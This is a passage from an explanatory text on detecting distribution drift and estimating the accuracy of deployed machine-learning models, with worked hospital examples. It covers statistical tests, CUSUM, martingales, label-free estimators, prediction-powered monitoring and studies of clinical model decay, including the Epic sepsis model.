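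Engineers can also train a second classifier, called a domain classifier, to tell recent scans from reference scans. They train it on half of each batch and test it on the other half. If it gets 560 of 1,000 test scans right, the batches almost certainly differ, because guessing would do that well less than once in 10,000 attempts. The scans it most confidently labels as recent give a clue to what has changed. Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022) found in *AutoML Two-Sample Test* that the test works better with the classifier's continuous scores than with its yes-or-no answers, which discard information.

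### Which tests detect the most

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these approaches on two collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs. They added noise, rotated and zoomed images, removed images of one class, and made tiny changes designed to fool the classifier. They altered between 10% and 100% of the images and tested batches of 10 to 10,000. The table shows how often some of the methods detected a change at the 5% significance level.

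| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the classifier's softmax outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on compressed images | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method overall runs one KS test on the classifier's confidence in each class. This is convenient because the hospital already has these outputs. The theory behind the method covers only label shift, but it also worked for most of the other changes. With 1,000 images, it detected 96% of the large changes but only 40% of the small ones.

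Later comparisons on medical images only partly agree. Roschewitz and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which output tests and domain classifiers again did better than MMD. In their own experiments, output tests were clearly the best at detecting a change in how common a disease was, but they detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients. In batches of 250 mammography exams, output tests detected 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, while MMD on features from trained networks detected at least 80%. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore run both kinds of test.

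Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, applied a similar combination to 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. The combination detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only once it reached 30%, and they could not explain why. It detected a 40% increase in male patients with 4,000 images per batch, but none of the increases they tried with 500. The hospital in the running example would need four days to collect 4,000 scans, and a small clinic might need months.

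### False alarms from daily testing

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm for one unchanged batch in 20. Engineers who test 100 features every day at that level will get about five false alarms a day. If the features are independent, they will get at least one on 99.4% of days.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so a feature triggers an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.05%. This reduces false alarms to about one every 20 days, or 18 a year. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%, engineers would have to lower the threshold to about 1 in 730,000, and the tests would then miss many real changes.

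Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 columns and no drift. With an alarm level of 0.2 and 50 records a day, the PSI gave a false alarm on all 30 days. It did so on about 12 days with 150 records, on fewer than two with 200, and on none with 300 or more. By the chi-squared formula, an unchanged column with ten bins and 50 records exceeds 0.2 about 35% of the time, so at least one of the 14 columns almost always triggers an alarm. Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction reduced false alarms from the KS and MMD tests, but the paper's detailed results show identical counts with and without it.

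### Adding up evidence from day to day

Daily tests treat each day in isolation, so they can miss a small change that persists for weeks. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the daily deviations. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for inspecting factory output. Its update rule for detecting a rise is

*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ*₋₁ + *xₜ* − *μ* − *k*)

where *xₜ* is today's value, *μ* is the normal average, and *k* is an allowance, usually half the rise that engineers want to detect. An alarm follows when *S* exceeds a threshold, *h*.

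Model B normally flags 80 scans a day. Suppose this number has a standard deviation of 8 and the engineers want to detect a rise of 8, so they set *k* to 4 and *h* to 40. Each day they add the number of flagged scans minus 84 to a running total, and reset the total to 0 if it goes negative.

| Day | Scans flagged | Minus 84 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 78 | −6 | 0 |
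| 3 | 91 | +7 | 7 |
| 4 | 96 | +12 | 19 |
| 5 | 88 | +4 | 23 |
| 6 | 99 | +15 | 38 |
| 7 | 94 | +10 | 48 (alarm) |

A simpler rule that waits for a day more than three standard deviations above average, which here means more than 104 flagged scans, would not have reacted because no single day was that high.

Raising *h* makes false alarms rarer, but real changes take longer to detect. The figures below assume that daily counts are independent and follow a bell curve.

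| Rule | Average days to a false alarm | Average days to detect a rise of 4 | Rise of 8 | Rise of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, *h* = 32 | 335 | 27 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| CUSUM, *h* = 40 | 930 | 38 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| Any day above 104 | 740 | 161 | 44 | 6.3 |

CUSUM has the greatest advantage for small, lasting changes. In the bad winter described earlier, when Model B flags about 166 scans a day, all three rules would raise an alarm on the first day.

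To use CUSUM, engineers have to know the normal average in advance. ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007, estimates it from a window of recent data. The software tries different ways of splitting the window into an older part with *n*₀ values and a newer part with *n*₁. In the simplest version, for values between 0 and 1, it discards the older part if the two averages differ by more than

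√[½ × (1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁) × ln(4*n*/δ)]

where *n* is the total number of values and δ is the permitted chance of a false cut at each step, say 5%. Suppose the window holds 400 scans, 20% of them from the new scanner, and that share then jumps to 50%. After 50 more scans, the required difference is 34 percentage points, so the 30-point jump is not yet enough. After 100 more it is 26 points, and the software discards the original 400 scans. While the data are stable the window keeps growing, which lets it detect smaller changes.

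Because δ applies to each step, false cuts can accumulate over years. Martingale tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how long monitoring lasts or how often engineers check the results. *WATCH* (2025) describes these tests as a series of bets that the data have changed.

1. **Rank the new scan.** The software finds the share of scans so far whose unfamiliarity scores are at least as high as the new one's. If nothing has changed, this p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
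2. **Bet on it.** The software starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by 1 + ε(*p* − 0.5) after each scan. A negative ε is a bet on low p-values. With ε = −1.8, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the wealth by 1.81 and one of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.19.
3. **Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches 100.** If nothing has changed, the multiplier averages 1, so the bets are fair. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%.

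Eight scans in a row with p-values of 0.05 would raise the wealth from 1 to 115. Engineers rarely know which way the p-values will move, so the software can spread its wealth over several values of ε.

The wealth can shrink during a long quiet period. If it has dropped to 0.01, it takes 16 equally unusual scans to trigger an alarm instead of eight. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes a version that is more sensitive to late changes because it keeps starting new bets. An undetected change also becomes harder to find, because the altered scans join the ones used for ranking. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) combines this kind of betting with a CUSUM alarm.

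*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) sets two goals for a monitor, a low chance of ever raising a false alarm and a short average wait before it detects a real change. CUSUM doesn't meet the first goal, because it will eventually raise a false alarm. If 100 hospitals each ran it with *h* = 40, they would together get about 39 false alarms a year. If they instead ran martingale tests with an alarm threshold of 100, on average at most one hospital would ever get a false alarm, but such a strict limit generally slows detection.

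### Why an alarm may not mean worse performance

When the hospital's scans go from 80% old scanner and 20% new scanner to an even split, the PSI is 0.42 regardless of how Model B's error rate changes. If Model B misreads 4% of scans from each scanner, its error rate stays at 4%. If it misreads 2% of scans from the old scanner and 12% from the new one, its error rate rises from 4% to 7%.

With enough data, a test can also detect changes too small to matter. In du Pisanie and colleagues' example, the share of men among 100,000 bank customers goes from 50% to 50.5%, and a KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton found a significant difference between the official training and test sets of a collection of handwritten digits, partly because the sixes leaned slightly differently. The difference appeared harmless. The tests also detected a change in another collection, where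 the classifier trained on objects photographed from one side and then saw them from the other. Accuracy did not fall, so this change appeared harmless too.

In Kore and colleagues' data from real patients, drift detection picked up the first wave of COVID-19 after a delay, while the classifier's average AUROC barely moved. They recommend re-evaluating a model when a drift alarm goes off, as well as checking its performance regularly. Averages can also hide problems. In their simulated changes, the scores for individual diseases moved more than the averages did.

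Badea and colleagues measured how well alarms predict harm by altering chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring them or reducing the contrast. Across their two networks, a monitor on compressed features raised an alarm in 97% of cases and a monitor on logits in 52%. They then tried to predict the rise in the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the true outcome (1 or 0). The feature measures did no better than always assuming an average rise, while the change in the network's average output probabilities cut the prediction error by about half. But a feature measure gave the best predictions of the fall in AUROC, so a monitor that predicts one kind of harm well can be poor at predicting another. The exact figures may not hold in a hospital, because the alterations were artificial and the networks were mediocre on these images, with AUROCs of 0.73 and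 0.71.

Earlier research cited in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that measures of drift correlated only weakly with actual losses in performance. One reason is that very different causes can produce the same change in the data. The paper gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because people are losing interest, in which case more of them will leave. It may also fall because a software fault fills in zeros for active listeners, who are no more likely to leave than before. According to the paper, engineers still rely on drift measures because they often have to wait months to learn whether a model's predictions were right.

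*On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (2022) reports that adding drift to 11 datasets significantly reduced accuracy for nearly every model, even when only the inputs changed. But *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (Vaquet and Hinder, 2026) cites a 2026 study that found only marginal losses on real datasets, so artificial drift may exaggerate the problem.

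Automatic responses to alarms can do harm. Vaquet and Hinder simulated 2,000 data streams, each with one sudden change, and reset the model whenever a detector raised an alarm. Resetting helped when the change was severe, but in the mildest case, models reset after a correct alarm made more errors than models that kept learning. More false alarms were associated with higher error in 26 of 36 combinations of data, model and detector, and with lower error in only two. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) found that classification accuracy can be high even when a detector raises many false alarms, so high accuracy does not show that the detector is good.

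Performance can also get worse while the inputs stay the same, as in the earlier example of stricter diagnostic criteria. Suppose 20 of the hospital's 50 daily pneumonia cases no longer count as pneumonia. Model B flags 18 of those 20, which are now false alarms, and it is now correct not to flag the other two. Its errors rise from 40 a day to 56, but no test on the scans or the model's outputs would detect the change.

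## Can accuracy be tracked without the right answers?

To measure accuracy in use, engineers must compare predictions with labels, which often arrive late. Leest and colleagues note that a bank may learn of a fraud only when a customer disputes the charge, and of a loan default only months after lending the money. In their data from the music service, each label arrives 37 days after the prediction, because the model scores a subscription seven days before it expires and a customer counts as lost only after 30 days past expiry without renewing.

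Some labels never arrive because an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes, a problem statisticians call selective labels. A bank can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and the hospital rarely learns the truth about scans that Model B leaves unflagged, because radiologists reread only 10% of them. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) correct for selective labels and covariate shift together. On intensive-care records, their estimates of a model's error were closer to the truth than estimates from methods that correct for only one. The correction assumes that the recorded features explain which cases got labels.

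### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose Model B labels 96% of scans correctly. If the scans stayed the same but every correct label were reversed, Model B would give the same outputs, but its accuracy would be 4%. A method that estimates accuracy from only the scans and the outputs would give the same estimate in both cases, so it would be wrong by at least 46 percentage points in at least one of them.

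No hospital will reverse every diagnosis, but smaller changes in the labels can be just as invisible in the inputs. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a case in which some labels change at random while the inputs stay the same. If one label in ten flipped, Model B's accuracy would fall to 86.8% with no change in the scans.

Even when the inputs do change, the same change can have different effects on accuracy. Suppose for simplicity that scans differ only in whether they show a shadow, and that Model B flags those that do. The number of flagged scans rises from 80 a day to 166. The cause may be a bad winter with 150 pneumonias a day. This is label shift, and Model B makes about 46 errors a day. The unlabelled scans would be the same if the hospital had instead started to receive more patients with shadows of all kinds, with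 each shadow as likely as before to be pneumonia. This is covariate shift, with about 98 pneumonias and 77 errors a day.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result. For an arbitrary classifier, old labelled data and new inputs determine the new accuracy only if an assumption about the shift makes it possible to work out how likely each label is for each new input. Every label-free method therefore depends on an assumption that the unlabelled data can't confirm.

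### Averaging the model's confidence

Confidence-based estimation averages the model's confidence in its top answer for each input and treats the result as the model's accuracy. If the average is 96% for last month's scans and 93% for this month's, estimated accuracy falls by three percentage points. The method assumes that the model is still calibrated on new data.

Neural networks are often overconfident, so engineers usually adjust the confidences first. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same number, chosen so that average confidence equals accuracy on old labelled data. For example, dividing logits of 2 and 0 by 2 lowers the confidence from 88% to 73%. When Garg and colleagues tested average confidence as an estimate of accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs, the adjustment reduced its average error from 24.6 points to 8.5. Some error remained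 because a model calibrated on old data is often miscalibrated on new data.

Calibrated probabilities can also be used to estimate how many cases a model misses. Suppose the average probability of pneumonia is 56% for Model B's 80 flagged scans and 0.54% for the other 920. The expected numbers of pneumonia cases are then 45 and 5, which gives a true positive rate of 90%. But if the real share among the unflagged scans is 1.1%, the probabilities are off by only about half a percentage point, yet Model B misses ten patients a day instead of five.

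A single temperature for all classes makes such errors more likely, because it can leave a model overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that makes a separate adjustment for each predicted class. It was tested on three image classification tasks with 197 shifts, nearly all of them artificial corruptions of small photographs. Across several confidence-based methods, separate adjustment reduced the average error in estimated true positive rates from 20.4 points to 15.0. If a hospital sees 50 patients with pneumonia a day, an error of 15 points would make the estimated number of missed cases wrong by seven or eight.

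### Counting the doubtful cases

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, estimates a model's error rate from the share of unlabelled inputs with confidence below a threshold. The confidences don't need to be accurate probabilities. Suppose Model B misreads 40 of 1,000 old labelled scans. The software sets the threshold so that exactly 40 of those scans have confidence below it, say at 62%. If 70 of the next 1,000 unlabelled scans fall below 62%, the estimated error rate is 7%.

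The 40 least confident scans needn't be the ones Model B misread, because only the totals have to match. The method assumes the totals still match on new data. Garg and colleagues compared it with average confidence and with the disagreement between two separately trained networks. The table shows how many percentage points each estimate was off by on average, after temperature scaling.

| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
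|---|---|---|---|
| New versions of ImageNet | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Corrupted ImageNet photographs | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

ATC was the most accurate in every row, but its error nearly tripled when the photographs showed subgroups that were absent from training. The hospital would face a similar change if its patients had a form of pneumonia that was not in Model B's training data.

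Garg and colleagues also analysed a simple model with one reliable feature and one misleading one, like the chest drains that helped classifiers to "detect" collapsed lungs. They proved that ATC estimates accuracy correctly if only the link between the misleading feature and the label changes. But ATC can overestimate accuracy if the reliable feature's range shrinks.

Later work adapts the method to other systems. *Ranked from Within* (2024) applies it to models that process both images and text, using an existing labelled benchmark to set the cut-off. This saves labelling but requires the same cut-off to work on a different set of questions. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares average confidence with a method that uses the mix of labels in the training data as a fixed reference. Most of the second method's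 estimates were within 0.1 (10 percentage points) of the true error rate, which may be adequate for a detector that often fails but would be useless for monitoring Model B, whose error rate is 4%.

### When models that agreed start to disagree

Engineers can also estimate the error rate as the share of new cases on which two networks from an ensemble disagree, but the estimate will be too low if the networks often make the same mistakes.

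*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement to raise an alarm instead of to estimate accuracy. Its method, D3M, trains a classifier with a range of plausible settings for its final layer, from which software can sample thousands of alternative versions. Before release, the software draws 1,000 batches of familiar cases. For each batch, it compares 5,000 sampled sets of predictions with the main classifier's and records the highest rate of disagreement. After release, it does the same for a batch of new cases and raises an alarm if the result is higher than, say, 90% of the recorded values.

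The idea is that when versions of the classifier fit the old data equally well but disagree about new cases, the old data can't show which of them is right. D3M assumes that the labelling rule stays the same, so it can't detect a hospital's switch to stricter diagnostic criteria. For an idealised version of D3M, Nguyen and colleagues prove that harmless shifts trigger false alarms at no more than the chosen rate, plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. They also prove that if the alternative versions can disagree with the main classifier as much on old data as on new, the detection rate is only of the same order as the false alarm rate, however many new cases the software checks.

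The table shows how often D3M detected changes known to reduce accuracy.

| Cases per batch | Heart disease records from other hospitals | New photographs of familiar classes | Tissue images from another hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

These rates are probably optimistic. Nguyen and colleagues chose settings that gave high detection rates and counted only training runs with a false alarm rate below 10% on familiar data. A hospital could check false alarms the same way, but it would have no examples of future harmful changes for tuning.

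They also tested D3M on records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, with a model that predicts death within 14 days. A model trained on records from before 2018 performed almost as well on later patients, up to 2021, and D3M raised fewer false alarms than other methods. Another model, trained on patients aged 18 to 52, did much worse as the share of patients over 85 increased. D3M and the other methods all detected this decline, so D3M's main advantage on these records was fewer false alarms.

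### Reproducing faults on old data

Leest and colleagues distinguish changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares a model's inputs. Earlier methods usually assume one or the other. Importance weighting gives more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the new ones, which assumes the population has changed. Optimal transport matches new cases to old ones and carries over the old labels, which assumes the recorded values have changed but the outcomes haven't.

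Leest and colleagues tested both methods on the music service's data, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of departing customers a model catches with the share of its alarms that are right. Each method was accurate only when its assumption was true. When customers really listened less, importance weighting misestimated F1 by 0.01 and optimal transport by 0.41. When a software fault replaced half the customers' listening figures with zeros, importance weighting was off by 0.16 and optimal transport by 0.05.

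Counterfactual model testing combines the two by recreating current conditions on old labelled data. Suppose the pipeline's records show that age is missing for 60% of new customers and that the software replaces each missing age with 33. Engineers make the same substitution for 60% of the old customers. They reweight the old customers to match the new population, using only features that the fault hasn't affected. They run the model on these altered records and compare its predictions with the old labels. To estimate what a repair would gain, they repeat the test with that one fault removed.

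When data was missing from the music service's records, this method's accuracy estimates were off by 3.0 points on average, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting, 6.3 for optimal transport and 13.5 for assuming that nothing had changed. Its estimates of the accuracy gained by a repair were off by 0.9 points on average. The faults were simulated, and in these tests the software had exact information about them. Estimates were less accurate when some faults went unidentified.

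A simulated 12-week deployment with five faults shows how engineers might use the results. In week 6, customer profiles failed to load for a large share of records, but fixing this would have gained little. Repairing a faulty list of payment types would have gained the most. In week 9, correcting a change in currency units was the best repair, but its estimated effect was slightly harmful in a test that ignored the change in population. By week 12, refreshing outdated listening figures would have lowered F1.

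The method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled. The fall occurred even without the simulated faults, and Leest and colleagues did not establish its cause. Reweighting can't reproduce a change in how customers with the same recorded features behave.

### Correcting machine labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered estimation needs some new labels but makes no assumption about how the data have changed. A judge model or another classifier labels a large batch of *N* cases, and people check a random sample of *n*. The estimated error rate is

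(1/*N*) Σᵢ *fᵢ* + (1/*n*) Σⱼ (*yⱼ* − *fⱼ*)

where *f* is 1 if the machine calls an answer wrong, and *y* is 1 if a person does. The first term is the average machine verdict over the large batch, and the second is the average correction from the human sample.

Suppose a judge model reviews 10,000 of the assistant's answers and flags 4% as wrong. People check 400 of those answers and find 14 errors that the judge missed and two answers that it wrongly flagged. The net correction is 12 / 400, or 3 percentage points, so the estimated error rate is 7%.

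The standard error is approximately

√[Var(*f*)/*N* + Var(*y* − *f*)/*n*]

or 1.0 point, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 9%. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 400 human checks. With a million machine verdicts instead of 10,000, the interval would hardly change, but with 1,600 human checks it would be half as wide.

The 400 human checks alone would give an interval of about ±2.5 points instead of ±2.0. Without the judge, people would have to check about 640 answers to reach ±2.0, so the judge saves them about 240 checks. A judge that made more mistakes would save fewer, and a very poor one could make the estimate less precise than the human checks alone. Engineers can prevent this by multiplying the machine verdicts in both terms by a weight, and lowering that weight towards zero if the judge turns out to be unreliable.

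The checkers must get the answers right, and the sample must be random. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) gives the example that patients in high-income areas may be more likely to have labels because they can attend medical appointments more easily. The paper corrects for this by estimating each person's chance of having a label and giving more weight to people who were unlikely to have one. The correction can fail if that chance depends on something nobody recorded.

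### Monitoring with a limit on false alarms

Zhang and colleagues turned this estimate into a continuous monitor called prediction-powered risk monitoring. It calculates a lower bound on the average error rate since release, and raises an alarm when that bound exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate plus a chosen tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a set limit, however bad the machine labels are. The limit also holds if the labelling rule changes, because fresh human labels reflect the change.

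In the language-model test, a small model answered questions from several benchmarks, and the questions became harder after step 200. At each step, the monitor received one answer with a true label and 15 without. The average error rate exceeded the tolerated level at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 for a monitor that used only the true labels. The choice of judge made a larger difference, with the average alarm coming at step 509 for the weakest judge and step 450 for the strongest, GPT-4.1.

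The false alarm rate stayed below its target throughout the language-model test. But the default limit in the experiments was lenient, allowing up to a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter limit would have delayed the alarms. In a test with increasingly noisy photographs, the error rate exceeded the tolerated level at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and the monitor using only true labels did so at about step 800. A third monitor, which used no labels after release, never raised one.

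Averaging errors since release also slows detection. Suppose Model B has an error rate of 4% for its first year and 8% after that, and the hospital tolerates a rise of one percentage point. Even with a perfect label for every scan, the average since release would take another 122 days to exceed 5%. Zhang and colleagues chose this average to detect lasting degradation, and they cite other methods that test the current error rate instead.

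### When a few labels are enough

The figures in the table below come from different tasks, so they give only a rough idea of how accurate each method is. All the methods also need labelled data from before the change, except the last two when they only estimate current accuracy.

| Method | Main assumption | New labels | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Calibration carries over to new data | None | Off by 7.3 points on average in MOVAL's tests |
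| ATC | The old cut-off still gives the right number of errors | None | Off by 4.4 points in the same tests |
| D3M | The labelling rule stays the same | None | Alarm only; detected 69% to 99% of harmful changes with 50 cases |
| Counterfactual testing | Engineers know the faults, and similar cases have similar outcomes | None | Off by 3 to 4 points on the music service's data |
| Prediction-powered estimation | The human-checked sample is random | A few | ±2.0 points with 400 labels in the example above |
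| Human labels alone | The sample is random | More | ±2.5 points with 400 labels in the same example |

A small labeled sample can estimate accuracy as well as the label-free methods do. Labeling about 85 randomly chosen examples gives an estimate that is off by 4.4 points or less on average, whatever the true accuracy. At one minute per answer, a person could check 85 of the assistant's answers in under an hour and a half. The best single method in MOVAL's tests, a version of ATC with separate adjustments for each class, was off by 2.9 points, and matching it would take about 190 labels.

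With 190 labels, the hospital would also have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in Model B's error rate from 4% to 8%, at a false alarm rate of 5%. Detecting a rise to 5% with the same reliability would take about 2,600 labels. Labelling random scans is a less efficient way to measure missed disease, because 190 scans would include only nine or ten pneumonias. Even so, about eight pneumonias would be enough to match the 15-point average error of MOVAL's estimated true positive rates.

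Where people can label cases within days, a small random sample is therefore usually a better way to measure accuracy than any of the label-free methods. The hospital could also calculate ATC every day at almost no cost and order extra labels when the estimate falls. It would still need to label some scans when the estimate is steady, because a change in diagnostic criteria wouldn't affect ATC. A bank can't get early labels for loans that take months to default, so in the meantime it has to choose a label-free method whose assumption it can defend.

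## How much accuracy do deployed systems lose, and what restores it?

Most prediction models get worse with age, but the size of the loss varies widely. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested four standard kinds of model, from a linear regression to a neural network, on 32 datasets. Two datasets recorded the weather in Basel, four recorded delays at outpatient clinics, 15 recorded flight delays at US airports, and 11 recorded share prices. For each of the 128 pairs of model and dataset, they simulated thousands of deployments. They picked a random date, trained the model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from some days or months later. They then calculated

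relative error = MSE at that age / MSE when new

where MSE is the mean squared error. Degradation appeared in 91% of the pairs.

That figure is the share of pairs in which error grew, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the models lost. How much a given rise in error matters also depends on how good the model was at first. Doubling the error of a model that explains 90% of the variation in the data leaves it explaining 80%, while a model that starts at 70% falls to 40%. The 128 results are also far from independent, because 26 of the 32 datasets cover flight delays or share prices. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) warns that the 91% is not an estimate of how many pathology tools will degrade.

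On the same weather data, a linear regression stayed accurate for several years, while a neural network worked well for a year and then deteriorated sharply. For other pairs of model and dataset, the typical error hardly changed but the gap between good and bad predictions widened, which a chart of the median error would not show.

Some systems decline much faster. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts engagement with questions on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Its AUROC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 in 52 weeks. By then it was ranking questions worse than chance, so some of the patterns it had learned had probably reversed.

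### Hospital models in use

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds.

| What the system predicts | AUROC before release | First 6 months | Later | Calibration slope before release | First 6 months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
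| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| A diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| A bad outcome after a CT or MR scan | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The calibration slope measures how well the spread of predicted risks matches reality. To calculate it, analysts convert each predicted risk *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and fit a line that relates these to the actual outcomes. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.71 and no other error, the actual risk is 11% when the predicted risk is 5%, and 73% when the predicted risk is 80%.

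In the first two systems, calibration had clearly worsened within six months, while AUROC had barely changed. The decline was associated with more missing inputs and slower data, such as laboratory results still pending when the model ran, and had little to do with changes in patient demographics. These are only associations, but they are useful to engineers because software can count missing inputs immediately, while outcome labels took between a day and eight weeks to arrive.

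Longer studies show the same pattern. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, trained models on patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on admissions up to 2012. According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), AUROC stayed around 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated risk as the share of admissions with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. The same paper describes a study of EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, using British and Irish operations from 2001 to 2011. Over that period, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%.

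*Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021) found 15 studies of clinical models that changed over time. All 11 that examined calibration reported that it worsened. Only three of the 12 that examined AUROC reported a fall, and all three used data from the same medical centre.

A model's AUROC can fall because the model is out of date or because this year's patients are harder to predict. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) rules out the second cause by comparing old and new models of suicide risk on patients from the same year. After eight years, AUROC was about 5% lower than a new model's with the most stable training method and over 17% lower with the least stable. A 17% loss would lower an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.66.

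Other models have stayed useful for years. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, tested models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury at two German hospitals on patients from as late as 2021. They found no significant change in AUROC from year to year, even during the COVID-19 pandemic. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis, but the models' net benefit did not change significantly:

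net benefit = true alarms / *N* − (false alarms / *N*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

Here *N* is the number of patients and *t* is the risk at which doctors would act. Doctors who act at a 10% risk count one missed case as being as bad as nine false alarms. A calibration shift changes the net benefit only if it moves some patients' predicted risk across *t*.

This evidence is limited because several of the researchers work for Dedalus, a healthcare software company, and the study tested the company's own models on stored records, not in live use. Sepsis and delirium were also rare, so a moderate fall in AUROC might not have been statistically significant. But *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland in which models that predict deaths in hospital also remained effective for more than a year.

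### The Epic sepsis model

A model can also perform badly at a hospital from its first day there. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only about 12% of those alerted had sepsis.

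The gap came largely from how each side defined a correct prediction. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and gave the model no credit for alerts that came after a clinician had acted. To show that the model had decayed, the hospital would have needed an earlier result from its own patients that used the same definition. An administrator who instead compared 0.63 with Epic's figures might have wrongly concluded that it had.

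Results also differ between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.83 from outside tests of the original model. Epic released a second version in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues compared both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The second version did better at every site, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

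All four health systems had tuned the second version on their own records before using it. The study can't show how much that helped, because Epic had also changed the type of model. Even after tuning, the alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital can't safely copy another hospital's threshold. At those thresholds, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model.

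### When a warning prevents the harm it predicts

A useful model can appear less accurate than it is when people act on its warnings. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients would develop sepsis without early treatment. A model warns doctors about 100 patients, including 40 of those 50. The doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 cases. The hospital's records then show 20 cases of sepsis, only 10 of them among the patients with warnings.

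| | What would have happened without treatment | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases | 50 | 20 |
| Share of cases with a warning | 80% | 50% |
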